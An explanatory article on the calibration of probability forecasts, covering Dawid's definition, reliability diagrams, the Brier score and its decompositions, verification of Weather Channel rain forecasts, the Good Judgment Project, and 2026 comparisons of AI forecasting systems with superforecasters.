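# Calibration of probabilistic forecasts: what it means, how it is measured, and why a single forecast cannot have it

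## What it means to read a forecast as a probability

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. The forecaster may be a person, a weather model or an image classifier. For each case, it gives a number q between 0 and 1, called the forecast. The outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Meteorologists did much of the early work on calibration because they forecast rain every day and soon learn whether it fell. Statisticians and computer scientists have since extended that work.

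The forecast q is a probability, while the outcome y is either 0 or 1. Suppose the forecast of rain for tomorrow is 0.3. The forecast will be off by 0.7 if it rains and by 0.3 if it stays dry, but neither result would show that 0.3 was wrong, because a 30% chance allows for both. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of recent theory, Gopalan and Hu (2025) contrast prediction with tasks like sorting a list, where everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. A perfect predictor would give the probability of the event in each case, given everything on record about that case, but we can observe only whether the event happened, not its probability.

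Calibration gets round this by judging many forecasts at once. The statistician Philip Dawid gave the standard statement in 1982: a forecaster is well calibrated if, as Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, put it, of the events to which he assigns 30 percent, the long-run proportion that occurs is 30 percent, and likewise for his other forecasts. In symbols:

E[y | q] = q

E stands for an average, and the upright bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the average outcome over all the cases that received the forecast q. Since the outcomes are ones and zeros, this average is the share of those cases in which the event happened, which is called the actual frequency, c(q). If it rained on 12 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.3, then c(0.3) is 12/40, or 0.3. The condition is that c(q) = q for every value of q that the forecaster uses.

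DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, list three readings of "average": the limit over an endless sequence of days, the count in a finite sequence, or the beliefs of an observer who is comparing forecasters. Most theorems use the limit, while data only provide a finite count, so a forecaster's record can suggest but not prove that they are calibrated.

### Two calibrated forecasters

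*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster ignores the past weather and says 50% every evening. It rains on half of the days, so he is calibrated. A second forecaster, who has a crystal ball, says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. She is always right, so she is calibrated too.

The first forecaster reports only the base rate, which is how often the event happens over all cases. Anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated in any climate by repeating it. The second forecaster's forecasts are sharper, meaning that they move away from the base rate towards 0 and 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. A forecaster who says 100% before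 dry days and 0% before wet ones is therefore as sharp as the crystal ball and wrong every day. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

Calibration is useful even though the man who says 50% has it, because it lets people use forecasts as probabilities when they make decisions. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so it is best to carry the umbrella whenever p is at least 0.1. If the forecasts are calibrated, one can use the forecast q in place of p. No other rule based on the forecasts alone does better, and the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. In the town with alternating rain, a person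 who listens to the first forecaster carries an umbrella every day, with an average loss of 0.05. The crystal ball reduces the loss to zero. Both listeners are right to trust their forecasts, but the first forecaster's are much less informative.

### The reliability diagram

To check calibration, one groups the forecasts by value and counts. Here are invented figures for a forecaster's 100 days:

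| Forecast q | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Frequency minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The first point here is on the diagonal, the second lies above it (rain came more often than forecast), and the last two lie below it, so this forecaster is too confident at the top of the scale. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of the absolute gaps between forecast and observed frequency.

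Over all 100 days, the average forecast was 0.34 and it rained on 34 days. Dawid calls this agreement overall calibration and treats it as a minimal sanity check. The invented forecaster passes it exactly, even though three of the four points are off the diagonal.

The number of days in each row matters as well. If it rained on 90% of days with a forecast of 0.9, ten such days would still include seven or fewer rainy ones about 7% of the time. So the last point, though farthest from the diagonal, is weak evidence against the forecaster. When forecasts take many values, such as 0.31 and 0.32, we have to group neighbouring values to get enough days to count. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, criticise the traditional diagrams because their shape is unstable under ad hoc choices of groups.

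Such comparisons predate the theory. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, compared the stated probabilities of 85 rain forecasts with the observed frequencies in a table in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It had rained after only half of the forecasts between 0.80 and 1.00, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, plotted four years of forecasts from Salt Lake City against the observed frequencies and printed the number of forecasts beside each point.

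### The Brier score

Brier's main subject was a different problem. Weather services had long graded their forecasters, and the grading schemes tempted them into "hedging": a forecaster could often do better by studying the scheme than by studying the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave him no reason to state anything but his real opinion. In its present form, the Brier score is the average of (q − y)² over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. (Brier added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

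Suppose that the event has probability p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the outcome is 1 and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is zero if he says q = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 if he says 0.7 and 0.30 if he says 1. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability he believes. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the score is the absolute difference between q and y instead of the squared difference, the same forecaster expects 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so he does best to exaggerate.

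There are many proper scoring rules besides Brier's. Foster and Hart (2026) observe in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty generates one, if the penalty is whatever the decision-maker loses by acting on the forecast. The umbrella decision generates a coarse one, because forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 lead to the same action and so receive the same penalty.

The algebra above also gives the average score on all the days with one forecast q. With the actual frequency on those days, c(q), in place of p, the average is c(q)(1 − c(q)) + (q − c(q))². Averaging over all forecasts splits the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, and the refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of days. For the invented forecaster, the total of 0.186 splits into 0.0075 for calibration and 0.1785 for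 refinement. If he had known the frequencies in advance and forecast them instead, he would have removed the first part and kept the second. A colleague who said 0.34 every day would have been calibrated but would have scored about 0.224, which is worse than the miscalibrated forecaster's 0.186.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the same point with alternating rain. To the two calibrated forecasters they add one who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones:

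| Forecast before a wet day | Forecast before a dry day | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains after every one of his 75% forecasts. But he separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so his listeners only need to learn that 75% means it will rain. His Brier score is a quarter of that of the forecaster who says 50%.

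The meteorologists Frederick Sanders and Allan Murphy developed this split in the 1960s and early 1970s. DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to every proper scoring rule and also gave a way to rank calibrated forecasters without a score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if a listener could produce the second's forecasts from the first's, using random draws if necessary. A listener can turn the crystal ball's forecasts into the constant 50% by ignoring them, but cannot recover them from the constant 50%. The forecaster who always states the base rate is at the bottom of this order, and the one who is always certain and always right is at the top. Many pairs in between cannot be ranked this way, because neither forecaster's forecasts can be produced from the other's. Ranking them requires choosing a scoring rule, and different rules may rank them differently.

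### Telling the forecaster's world from the real one

Dawid proved in a 1982 article that a forecaster who revises his probabilities by the rules of probability theory as each day's weather comes in must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. This holds over all days, and over any endless selection of days in which each day is chosen using only what was known the day before. Dawid thought this result awkward for the theory that rational belief consists in following those rules, because real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated and sensible ones doubt that they will be. The result still gives a reason to test calibration, because a long-run failure is something the forecaster's own probabilities had ruled out.

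If it rains on every odd day and no even day, the man who always says 50% is calibrated over the whole calendar. On the odd days alone, his average forecast is still 50% but the frequency of rain is 100%, which is as far off as a constant forecast of 50% can be. The crystal ball is calibrated on any selection of days.

Gopalan and Hu build this dependence into the meaning of calibration. They compare the real world with an imagined one that has the same forecasts, but where it rains with probability q on every day with forecast q. Each day in either world gives a pair, the forecast and the outcome. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if these pairs have the same distribution in both worlds. Because the forecasts occur in the same proportions, the distributions can differ only in how often it rains on days with a given forecast q. That share is q in the imagined world and c(q)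 in the real one. Calibration therefore means that someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell the two worlds apart.

A forecaster might say there is a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. If the weather were instead random, with a 50% chance of rain each day, slips recording only the forecast and the outcome would read "50%, rain" and "50%, dry" in about equal numbers, just as the real slips do. An observer who also had the dates would notice the alternation within a week or two.

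Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give different numbers for the same day. Gopalan and Hu mention one who says 60% and another who says 30%, and find no contradiction, because each number describes a different group of days. On a wet day in Dawid's town, 50% is the frequency of rain among all days, and 100% is the frequency among the days when the crystal ball forecasts rain. The calibration test does not address whether that one day also has a true probability of its own, since it only compares forecasts with outcomes.

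## Rain forecasts on the Weather Channel, 2004 to 2006

In the United States, a 30% chance of rain officially means a 30% probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow will fall at a particular measuring point during the forecast period, which is often twelve hours. It does not measure how heavy the rain will be or how long it will last. According to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, the US Weather Bureau, the predecessor of the National Weather Service, began trying out such forecasts in the 1950s and made them part of its public forecasts nationwide in 1965.

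Rain at one point is a different event from rain somewhere in the city, and the second can be much more likely. Wilks retells a model that the meteorologist Edward Epstein published in 1966, in which circular showers fall at random over a large region that contains a circular forecast area. If the probability of rain at a point is P, the probability that rain touches the forecast area somewhere is

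1 − (1 − P)^k, with k = (1 + 1/√Q)²,

where Q is the size of one shower divided by the size of the forecast area. For showers as large as the forecast area, k is 4, so a 30% chance at each point means a 76% chance of rain somewhere in the area. For storms a hundred times as large, k is 1.21 and the second figure is only 35%.

Forecasters mixed these events up too. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, mention a questionnaire showing that almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters often worked with definitions other than the official one. In St. Louis, Murphy and Winkler also asked 14 forecasters for the probability of rain at each of five gauges and, separately, for the probability of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is rain in the area, so the area probability can never be lower than the highest of the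 five. It was lower in 59 of 770 cases. In another 685 the two were equal, which is correct only if any rain in the area is certain to reach the gauge with the highest probability.

A forecaster's calibration depends on what counts as the event. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to then, describes a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, about 3,000 each for six-hour and twelve-hour periods. It was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain, meaning less than 0.01 inch. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the twelve-hour forecasts were too low. If traces did not count, the six-hour forecasts were too high and the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated.

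### The National Weather Service in the 1960s and 1970s

Murphy and Winkler tested National Weather Service forecasters at work because few other people stated probabilities every day. Forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle gave the probability of rain for the next day twice, once before and once after seeing the output of a computerised forecasting system. Overall, these 7,188 forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

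Four forecasters in Denver predicted high and low temperatures. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that across 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size in so few forecasts. The other two forecasters used ranges of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and stated how likely the temperature was to fall inside. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, their probabilities were too high throughout. Both pairs worked in the same office, with the same weather, on nearly the same task, so the form of the question may explain why one pair did better, but with only two forecasters in each pair, the difference may also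 come from the individuals.

The largest record of the period came from the Weather Bureau, which compared forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968 with the weather that followed. Each curve in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency was 0.03 for the first period after the forecast and 0.05 for the third. Murphy told the reviewers that he trusted these figures more than the experimental ones because they came from routine work by forecasters with more practice in using probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

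### 169,163 forecasts and a test for each value

The Weather Channel, a cable television network with a popular website, was one of the largest private companies supplying weather forecasts to Americans. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked its rain forecasts from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. Past forecasts were not available, so they copied new ones from the website every day for one city in each of the fifty states. They dropped eight cities whose nearest weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation, which left 42. Each day the website gave ten forecasts per city, from the same day (lead time 0) to nine days ahead, for a total of 169,163. Each forecast was the probability of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., in steps of 0.1. There were only eleven possible values, so Bickel and Kim could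 sort the forecasts by value and count the wet days in each group.

The observed frequency will rarely match the forecast exactly, even if the forecaster is calibrated. Suppose that he forecasts f on N days and that the chance of rain really is f on each of them, independently of the others. Each outcome then has variance f(1 − f), and the average of N outcomes has variance f(1 − f)/N. For large N this average follows a bell curve closely, so 99 times out of 100 it lies within

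f ± 2.576 × √( f(1 − f)/N ).

Bickel and Kim treated a forecast value as miscalibrated if the observed frequency fell outside this band. They left out values that the Weather Channel had used fewer than 40 times at a given lead time, for which the bell curve can be a poor approximation. These are the bands for the same-day forecasts:

| Same-day forecast | Times issued | 99% band for a calibrated forecaster | Observed frequency |
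|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,316 | exactly 0% | outside |
| 10% | 2,469 | 8.4% to 11.6% | outside |
| 20% | 4,930 | 18.5% to 21.5% | outside |
| 30% | 2,065 | 27.4% to 32.6% | outside |
| 40% | 799 | 35.5% to 44.5% | inside |
| 50% | 909 | 45.7% to 54.3% | inside |
| 60% | 602 | 54.9% to 65.1% | inside |
| 70% | 234 | 62.3% to 77.7% | inside |
| 80% | 606 | 75.8% to 84.2% | inside |
| 90% | 175 | 84.2% to 95.8% | inside |
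| 100% | 233 | exactly 100% | outside |

The bands for 0% and 100% have no width, because a single exception proves a certain forecast wrong. Bickel and Kim consider this a good reason to avoid both values. They found that people could use forecasts from 40% to 90% without adjusting them. But those six values made up only 3,325 of the 17,338 same-day forecasts, about 19%. A value that is seldom used also passes more easily. The 70% forecasts would have passed if it had rained on anywhere from 62% to 78% of those days.

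The most common forecast, 20%, was by far the worst calibrated. If it had been calibrated, rain would have followed about 986 of the 4,930 forecasts, and the band runs from 914 to 1,058. It rained after about 271 of them, or 5.5%.

The test treats the forecasts as independent, but a single storm can bring rain to several cities on the same day, and a forecaster who misjudges it will be wrong in all of them. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, who later used the same test in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), acknowledge that the true band must be wider, by an unknown amount. To reach down to 5.5%, it would have to be about ten times as wide, which would require the 4,930 forecasts to carry no more information than about 50 independent ones. That is hard to believe of forecasts spread over 42 cities and more than a year. Dependence therefore does not change the result for this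 value, though it could well matter for the values that failed narrowly.

With only eleven values, we can work out the ECE value by value, without grouping neighbouring forecasts. For the 20% forecasts, the share is 4,930/17,338 = 0.284 and the gap is 0.200 − 0.055 = 0.145, so they contribute

0.284 × 0.145 = 0.041.

The average same-day forecast was 0.232 and it rained on 18.0% of the days, so the forecasts were 0.052 too high overall. The 20% forecasts account for 0.041 of that, or nearly four-fifths. The ECE must be at least 0.052, whatever the other ten gaps are, because it adds up absolute gaps, so forecasts that are too low cannot cancel ones that are too high.

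### Why the low forecasts were too high

Bickel and Kim discussed the results with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the Weather Channel, and traced the likely cause to an editing tool. The company's computers produced a first forecast. Human forecasters could then change the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", but they did not edit the probability directly. An algorithm looked for the smallest change in a list of weather variables that would make them consistent with the new description. The software counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it treated 5%, 10% and 20% as nearly the same, and nothing in the procedure lowered a dry day's probability to its proper level. Bickel and Kim offer this as an apparent explanation and did not test it by changing the tool. It does fit another oddity in the data. In same-day and one-day-ahead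 forecasts, the company issued 10% much less often than either 0% or 20%.

The company also set its twelve-hour probability of rain to the highest of the hourly probabilities. The chance of rain at some time in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any one of them, so this rule would make the forecasts too low and cannot explain forecasts that were too high.

The same-day figures may somewhat exaggerate the miscalibration. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts in the late morning, Central time, and had to ignore any rain before then, so in the eastern cities they counted fewer than twelve hours. The frequency of rain was 0.032 lower for same-day forecasts than for next-day ones, while the average forecast was only 0.013 lower. If some forecasts still allowed for rain in the morning, the uncounted hours explain part of the extra gap. But the next-day forecasts, which covered the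 full twelve hours, were also miscalibrated at 0%, 10% and 20%.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters overstate rain on purpose, or at least out of caution, because people complain more about getting wet without an umbrella than about carrying one on a dry day. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested this for a 1951 experiment in which eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave 1,095 rain probabilities that were too high over most of the range. Caution could also explain why the Weather Channel's forecasts of 50% and 60% passed the test. Someone who hears 60% will take an umbrella anyway, so a cautious forecaster has most to gain by raising low probabilities, where the number can change what people do. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to tell whether caution or the editing tool was responsible. The forecasts for eight days ahead are better evidence. They overstated rain by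 0.052 on average, as much as the same-day forecasts, although human forecasters hardly ever changed them.

Even if caution was the motive, it would be a poor reason for raising the forecast. In the umbrella example, the loss was 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for getting wet, so the listener's threshold was 10%, which already allows for getting wet being worse. If he hears 20%, he takes the umbrella, and if the real chance is 5.5%, his average loss is 0.1 × 0.945 = 0.095. If he had heard 5.5%, he would have left it at home, with an average loss of 0.9 × 0.055 = 0.050. His loss is nearly twice as large because the forecast adds caution to a threshold that already includes it. A listener with a threshold of 30% would leave the umbrella at home either way. Wilks argues more generally that probabilities separate the forecaster's job from the decision-maker's, since only the decision-maker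 knows how bad each mistake would be for him.

### Forecasts for days further ahead

The Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate b is b(1 − b). Meteorologists often report a forecaster's percentage improvement on this, called the skill score. A skill score of 0% means the forecaster did only as well as repeating the base rate would have, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

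| Days ahead | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.095 | 35.9% |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.212 | 0.113 | 32.4% |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.140 | 16.1% |
| 6 | 0.231 | 0.212 | 0.158 | 5.4% |
| 7 | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.167 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.188 | −12.0% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 0.209 | 0.179 | −8.2% |

Skill declines with lead time because the weather a week ahead is hard to predict, but calibration need not decline with it. Bickel and Kim point out that events forecast at 30% should happen 30% of the time, whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. A forecaster who knows less should stay closer to the base rate. The forecasts would then be less sharp but still calibrated, and their skill score would fall toward zero but not below it.

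The Weather Channel's forecasts became sharper at the longest lead times, when they should have been most cautious. Human forecasters rarely edited anything beyond six days, so the forecasts for days seven to nine came from computers. Eight days ahead, the computers forecast 60% on 4,082 of 16,815 occasions and 0% on 3,395, but 50% only 95 times. Nine days ahead, the frequency of rain after the various forecasts ranged only from 12% to 32%, so calibrated forecasts from this system would all have had to fall within that range. The forecasts that people edited were much better than the unedited ones, but the forecasters' tool seems to have caused the overstatement at the low end.

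### Murphy's three terms

The previous section split the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. Murphy published a version in 1973 that also splits the refinement score, showing what a forecaster gains by telling wet days from dry ones. Let w(q) be the share of days with forecast q, and let b be the base rate.

The actual frequencies c(q), weighted by w(q), average out to b. The refinement score is therefore

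Σ w(q) c(q)(1 − c(q)) = b − Σ w(q) c(q)².

The spread of the frequencies around the base rate is

Σ w(q) (c(q) − b)² = Σ w(q) c(q)² − b².

Adding the two lines gives b − b², or b(1 − b). So the refinement score equals b(1 − b) minus the spread, and the whole Brier score is

b(1 − b) + Σ w(q) (q − c(q))² − Σ w(q) (c(q) − b)².

The first term is the uncertainty, which depends only on how often it rains. The second is the calibration score, which Murphy called reliability, although a higher number means less reliable forecasts. The third is the resolution, which lowers the score. It is large if the forecaster sorts the days into groups in which the frequency of rain is far from the base rate, whatever probabilities he gives them. A forecaster who always says b is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so his score equals the uncertainty.

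For the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, the uncertainty is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. The Brier score was 0.095, so the resolution exceeded the reliability term by 0.148 − 0.095 = 0.053. Dividing this difference by the uncertainty gives the skill score of 36%.

Suppose that the company had replaced every same-day forecast of 20% by 5.5%. On those days the average score was

0.055 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.945 × 0.2² = 0.073,

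and it would have been 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.052 instead. The improvement of 0.021 applies to 28.4% of the forecasts, which makes 0.006 over all of them. The Brier score would have fallen from 0.095 to 0.089 and the skill score would have risen to about 40%. The change costs nothing in resolution, because the same days stay together in one group and only the label on the group is different. It is also a small gain for correcting so gross an error. The square of a gap of 0.145 is only 0.021, and most of the 0.095 comes from uncertainty that the forecasters did not resolve. A reader who saw only the Brier scores would not have guessed that the most common forecast was nearly four times too high.

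A Brier score can be calculated for each day separately. A forecast of 20% before a dry day scores 0.04, whatever happened on other days. But no part of this 0.04 can be assigned to reliability or resolution, because both terms contain c(q), which is a property of a group. If we treated each of the 17,338 days as its own group, c(q) would be 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. The reliability term would then equal the whole Brier score, 0.095, and the resolution would equal the uncertainty, 0.148. The equation would still hold (0.148 + 0.095 − 0.148 = 0.095), but every forecast other than 0 or 1 would count as miscalibrated, however skilled the forecaster.

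The result also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Over the whole period, the same-day forecasts of 40% passed the test, but Bickel and Kim found that from April to September all the forecasts below 50% were too high. The average same-day forecast in those months was 26.2%, though it rained on only 17.6% of the days. In the cooler months, the average forecast was 21.0% and it rained on 18.1% of the days.

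### Nearly 13 million forecasts, 2008 to 2010

Bickel and colleagues repeated the exercise with forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They compared the Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company in San Francisco whose forecasts come in steps of 1% and so take about a hundred values. They did not include same-day forecasts. The Weather Channel's results for some regions are available as tables, with all lead times from one to nine days taken together:

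| Region | Rain after a 20% forecast | Rain after a 50% forecast | Rain after a 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central states | 18% | 56% | 44% |
| Southeast | 17% | 66% | 48% |
| California and Nevada | 16% | 50% | 46% |

The 20% forecasts were now only slightly too high. The same-day forecasts are missing, so this does not prove that the company had fixed the old fault. Lowering these forecasts to 5.5% based on the earlier same-day results would have made them much worse, which shows the danger of applying a correction outside the group it came from. The problem with the 60% forecasts persisted, and in all three regions it rained less often after a 60% forecast than after a 50% one. The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead explain much of this. In the central states, rain followed a 60% forecast 38% of the time at eight days and 34% of the time at nine.

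The researchers collected National Weather Service forecasts for one to three days ahead, which had better skill scores than the Weather Channel's in nearly every region and season. In the cooler half of the year, the Service's next-day forecasts scored 47% and the Weather Channel's scored 42%. The Service's forecasts were too low on average, although forecasters worried about complaints over unexpected rain would be expected to forecast too high. In the warm season, its three-day forecasts averaged 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Some of this shortfall may come from how the Service displayed its forecasts. It did not show a probability of 0% and seldom showed one of 10%, so the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

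In the warm season, most of the Service's forecast values failed the 99% test, but the bands are very narrow because there were about 250,000 forecasts for each lead time. If a forecaster says 20% on 50,000 days, the band runs from 19.5% to 20.5%, so a frequency of 21% fails. The test shows whether chance could explain a gap, and with enough data it detects gaps too small to matter in practice. Murphy's reliability term measures the size of the gaps, and the Service did well by this measure because the term was only about a tenth of the resolution. The failed tests therefore don't undermine Wilks's advice to use the Service's probabilities at face value.

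## Forecasting tournaments on events that happen only once

The Weather Channel issued its same-day forecast of 20% on 4,930 occasions, but a particular election or war happens only once. In 2011, for example, people in a forecasting tournament had to estimate how likely it was that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. To check calibration on such questions, researchers pool unlike ones. They group all the questions to which a forecaster gave about 70%, whatever the subject, and count how many of the events happened.

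### What the pool assumes

The condition c(q) = q does not require the cases in a group to be alike. A 20% day in Seattle and a 20% day in Phoenix may have little in common except the forecast. But someone who uses the record to decide how far to trust the next forecast has to assume that the next question comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, and that the forecaster will treat it in the same way. Tournament questions are an unusual mix because organisers need clear answers fairly soon. In the tournament with the Berlusconi question, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. A good record on such questions is therefore weak evidence about a forecast for 2050.

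Chance can more easily produce a gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies when the pooled questions have few independent outcomes. A single financial crisis can settle a dozen questions about banks, governments and exchange rates, so those questions may not provide a dozen independent outcomes.

The main objection to pooling is that errors on different subjects can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 questions, 100 about elections and 100 about wars, and the event happens in 90 of the election questions and 50 of the war questions. That is 140 out of 200, or 70%, so she is calibrated in the pool even though her forecasts are 20 points too low on elections and 20 points too high on wars. Sorting the questions by subject exposes the problem, but it leaves fewer questions in each group, and there is no natural place to stop, since one could also separate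 civil wars from border wars.

The objection is weaker when the pooled forecasts are miscalibrated. The frequency in the pool is a weighted average of the frequencies in the subjects, so if it differs from the forecast probability, the frequency in at least one subject must differ too. Pooled results are therefore stronger evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated than that she is well calibrated.

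### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran the tournament. Five university groups recruited their own volunteers and submitted daily probabilities, which IARPA graded by the Brier score. After two years, IARPA dropped four of the groups and kept the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. In Tetlock's earlier survey, political experts had been persistently overconfident, but they had worked without training, practice or prompt feedback.

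Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 3%, and this overconfidence was most evident in the most confident forecasts. An hour of training halved it over the following year, and training combined with teamwork cut it to 1%. As news came in about a question, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

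The half a million forecasts provide much less evidence than half a million independent ones would. The roughly 1,400 forecasts for each question shared one outcome, so a single surprise could make more than a thousand forecasts wrong in the same direction. The 3% is also a difference between averages over all subjects, so the cancelling described above could make it smaller than the errors on particular subjects.

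The superforecasters were the best of these volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project took the 60 top performers of the first year, about 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and they did not. These are second-year Brier scores by the time of the forecast, on Brier's original scale, which doubles the figures:

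| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Mellers and her colleagues found that training, teamwork and grouping top performers together each improved both calibration and resolution. Most of the superforecasters' lead must have come from resolution, meaning that they were better at telling which events would happen. In the first week, their Brier scores were about 0.1 lower, on the usual scale, than those of untrained individuals. Poor calibration adds much less than that to a score. If a forecaster's every number is off by 3 points, his score rises by only 0.03², or 0.0009, and if every number is off by 10 points, it rises by only 0.01.

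### People and AI systems in 2026

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on future events ("market questions"). Software generates the rest from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics ("dataset questions"). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. This does not show that they are equally accurate. The institute also warned that its last superforecaster predictions dated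 from 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical extrapolation.

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company criticized the human side of the comparison for relying on a single snapshot from July 2024 of superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating. It also argued that many market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions, and that nobody has checked whether the best systems forecast independently or repeat the market prices they see. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

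In the experiments of Mellers and her colleagues, team members beat people working alone in both years, which supports the point about teams. The charge of copying fits the leading system less well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. An entry that repeated this price exactly would score zero relative to it, and 442 entries did significantly worse. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, beat it by 0.017, so neither can have just repeated it. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests, but Dominus argues that these two should be judged separately because they were of interest before the analysis began.

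Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by asking people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In each season, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") face a team of the ten best bots, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
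| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

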